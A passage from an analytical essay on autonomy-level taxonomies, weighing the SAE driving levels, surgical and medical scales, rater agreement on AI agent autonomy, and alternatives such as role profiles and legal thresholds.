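Two systems with the same profile can differ in their operating domain. For dentistry, Shujaat would define the domain by the setting, the type of imaging, the kind of patient, the procedure, any reasons not to perform it, and how long a step remains reversible. Children may move during a scan, their teeth and jaws are still growing, and a caregiver has to consent for them. He therefore thinks a level of autonomy acceptable for adults may be too high for children.

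The profile also leaves out how much harm a mistake could do, which the IMDRF matrix is meant to grade. Lee and colleagues accept that their levels don't fully capture risk, because risk depends on the procedure.

The scale also leaves out how long a person has to intervene. A doctor with a day to cancel a prescription and a trader with a few seconds to stop an algorithm both count as able to take over, though only the doctor has time to think.

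Finally, "a person" could be an anaesthetist at the bedside, a sleeping child with an insulin pump, or a loan applicant who doesn't know that a score decided her case. These people differ greatly in skill and in their power to change the outcome.

Adding these four details would make the description more accurate but the profiles harder to rank. If each became another yes-or-no question, there would be 512 profiles. The longest ranked sequence would contain only ten of them, and there could be a group of as many as 126 in which no two could be ranked against each other.

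### The case against the SAE levels

Critics have also found problems with the levels in driving, where the scale works best. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* draws on a three-hour workshop with seven European experts, along with media coverage and owners' manuals. It argues that only Levels 0 and 5 are clear to consumers, although most of the technology on sale is between Levels 1 and 3. Cruise control and lane keeping are both Level 1 but feel very different to a driver, and switching on both moves the car to Level 2. Not all lane keeping counts as Level 1, however, because J3016 excludes systems that act only for a moment.

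Some newer Level 2 systems can start a lane change themselves and let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Drivers may find it hard to tell these systems from Level 3, where the driver no longer has to watch the road. Some manufacturers advertise them as "L2+", which suggests that they are nearly Level 3, although the driver must still watch the road.

The paper cites a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, though no Level 3 car had yet reached the European market. This shows serious confusion, but not that the levels caused it. Product names are at least as likely a cause, since another study found the word "pilot" in the names of Level 2 features on four out of ten vehicles. The paper also found that manufacturers use the levels in publicity but not in the owners' manuals of the six Level 2 systems it checked. A buyer might therefore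 see the level in an advertisement but not in the manual that explains her duties.

Stayton and Stilgoe (2020), in *Technology and Society*, argue that a numbered scale encourages the public to believe, wrongly, that automation increases in a straight line, that it simply replaces human work, and that more of it is better. The scale also draws attention to sensors and computing power and away from roads, maps and other infrastructure, which may matter just as much.

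They point out that developers gave the same Level 4 label to Waymo's cars on public roads in Arizona and to slow shuttles on separate tracks at Heathrow Airport, though the two had little in common. They also object to calling a test car Level 4 while a safety driver is responsible for it, because people on the road face the risks of a system that depends on a human backup. SAE bases the level on the intended design, which is useful to engineers, but pedestrians have more reason to care about how the car works today.

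Level 5 is a very demanding standard, but it isn't a contradiction. J3016 requires a Level 5 car to drive only within its own region of the world, and only in conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage. Stayton and Stilgoe therefore go a little too far when they call Level 5 nonsensical because every real system has limits and a car that can handle Phoenix might be unable to drive in Rome or New Delhi.

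Specialists in how people work with machines have similar doubts about levels in general. Jamieson and Skraaning describe "a crisis of confidence" in such frameworks. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, researcher John Lee thinks looking at a system from several perspectives may work better than refining the single question of who does what.

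### Do independent raters agree?

A level is of little use if two careful people would assign different ones to the same system. Cihon, Stein and colleagues tested whether raters agree about software agents in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025). Three researchers read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a framework for AI agents, and rated five features of each as lower, middle or higher in autonomy. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

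| Feature | Agreement |
|---|---|
| How the agents' interactions are organised | 0.67 |
| How the system involves a human | 0.65 |
| What environment it runs in | 0.60 |
| How well people can see what it is doing | 0.47 |
| What actions it can take | 0.30 |
| All ratings together | 0.64 |

Overall agreement between the raters was fairly good, but they agreed poorly about actions, which matter a great deal for risk. Developers can add their own tools to an agent, so the raters couldn't always tell from the framework's settings what the agent could do. Agreement about human involvement was better, but Cihon and colleagues admit that the rating is hard to interpret. They ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click.

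Ten applications are a small sample, and none of this directly tests the medical or driving levels. Lyell's team agreed much more closely on the autonomy of medical devices, but worked from documents that often stated who was responsible. The two studies suggest that raters agree more when the roles are already written down than when they have to work them out.

Published levels can also hide disagreement among reviewers. For *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery*, at least two reviewers independently recorded each system's level on Yang's scale, and another settled any conflicts. This is good practice, but a final level doesn't show how many reviewers first chose a different one. Lee and colleagues' main text gives no measure of agreement for their 49 robots.

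The meaning of a level can change when other researchers cite it. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* repeats the finding that 6% of US surgical robots are at Level 3, but describes them as able to do tasks "such as suturing or tissue manipulation". The three robots at that level mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. A surgeon who read only the later paper could think that robots that suture on their own were already on sale.

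### The case for keeping levels

SAE defends its levels first as an aid to communication. It intends the standard to clarify the driver's role, help lawmakers decide which systems a rule covers, and save time by providing a shorthand. SAE International's *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) credits the standard with giving engineers a common vocabulary during its first ten years. Hospitals and car buyers have limited time, so a short label they remember may help them more than a thorough description they never read.

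Levels can also force a maker to commit itself. A company that claims Level 4 for a driving feature is saying that the system will handle every fallback within its operating domain. Ordinary prose makes it much easier to be vague about who acts when something fails. But this advantage depends on how the levels are defined, and Yang's surgical scale lacks it because it leaves out fallback.

Levels work particularly well within a single task. If jobs pass to the machine in a fixed order, every product can be placed on the same scale, and ranking the products doesn't require judging which job matters more. The first five steps of the insulin ladder come close to this. Stayton and Stilgoe acknowledge that levels have worked better where the environment is controlled. Passenger trains have four grades of automation, and London's Victoria line has been automated since 1968.

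The 57% figure for unranked pairs also overstates the difficulty in practice, because it counts every profile equally, while real products cluster around a few designs. Most US surgical robots, for example, are at Level 1, with the surgeon controlling every movement.

Critics have found it hard to produce anything better. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* cites a study that looked for clearer names and found no ideal ones for Levels 2, 3 and 4, and a review showing that an older ten-level scale causes its own confusion. PAVE's *A User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* offers categories based on how people use the car, to supplement the SAE levels in public discussion. But the guide still says that higher numbers indicate more capable technology, which SAE denies.

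### Three alternatives and their costs

The main alternatives are to state the operating domain beside the level, to list who does each job, or to replace the scale with one or more legal thresholds. The table shows each alternative applied to the screener and the robot, using a legal threshold invented for the comparison.

| Alternative | Retinal screener | Bone-milling robot |
|---|---|---|
| Level and operating domain | Bitterman Level 3 or 4, for people aged 22 or older with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | LASR Level 3, for hip and knee surgery |
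| Profile of roles | Software proposes and chooses; people carry out; a specialist can catch false positives, but nobody checks negatives | Software proposes; surgeon chooses, watches and takes over; robot carries out |
| Threshold: must a professional approve the machine's decision before it takes effect? | No, for the diagnosis | Yes |

Stating the operating domain alongside the level is the smallest change, and SAE already recommends it. It would have distinguished Waymo's cars from the Heathrow shuttles. But a description of the domain can be long and technical, so people will be tempted to quote only the level. Adding the domain also doesn't remove the value judgement built into the level. Both machines in the table could be at "Level 3", but the two numbers come from different scales, so a hospital can't use them to decide which machine needs closer supervision.

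Researchers have long used profiles of roles. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens) separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gives each its own level. Lyell's stages and the IEC's four functions are medical versions of the same idea. *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) instead uses two axes, with five levels of automation and five of technical autonomy.

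A profile is the most useful of the three to a hospital that has to assign staff, because it shows which jobs still need someone. But it is harder to remember and gives raters more chances to disagree. If two raters had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of five answers, independently of the others, they would agree on the whole profile about 59% of the time. They could see which answers they disagreed on, whereas two raters who choose Levels 3 and 4 may not know why they disagree. A profile also doesn't give regulators a cut-off, so someone still has to decide which combinations need stronger evidence or closer supervision.

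According to SAE International, some US state laws set a cut-off on the scale by defining "autonomous" as roughly Level 3 and above. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* proposes a simpler division for consumers, between "driving" and "riding". *Driving Automation Definitions* gives a similar test, in which you're still driving if you're expected to pay attention.

A threshold is easy to remember and makes the value judgement explicit, because lawmakers have to say which question matters. But it leaves out all differences between cases on the same side of the line, and some cases don't fit on either side. For example, a commuter in a Level 3 car isn't driving while the system is on, but she can't ride like a passenger because she may have to take the wheel.

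Thresholds also give companies a reason to stay just on the side with lighter requirements, for example by adding an approval step that doctors click through. Requiring meaningful review would reduce this problem, but the threshold would no longer be simple.
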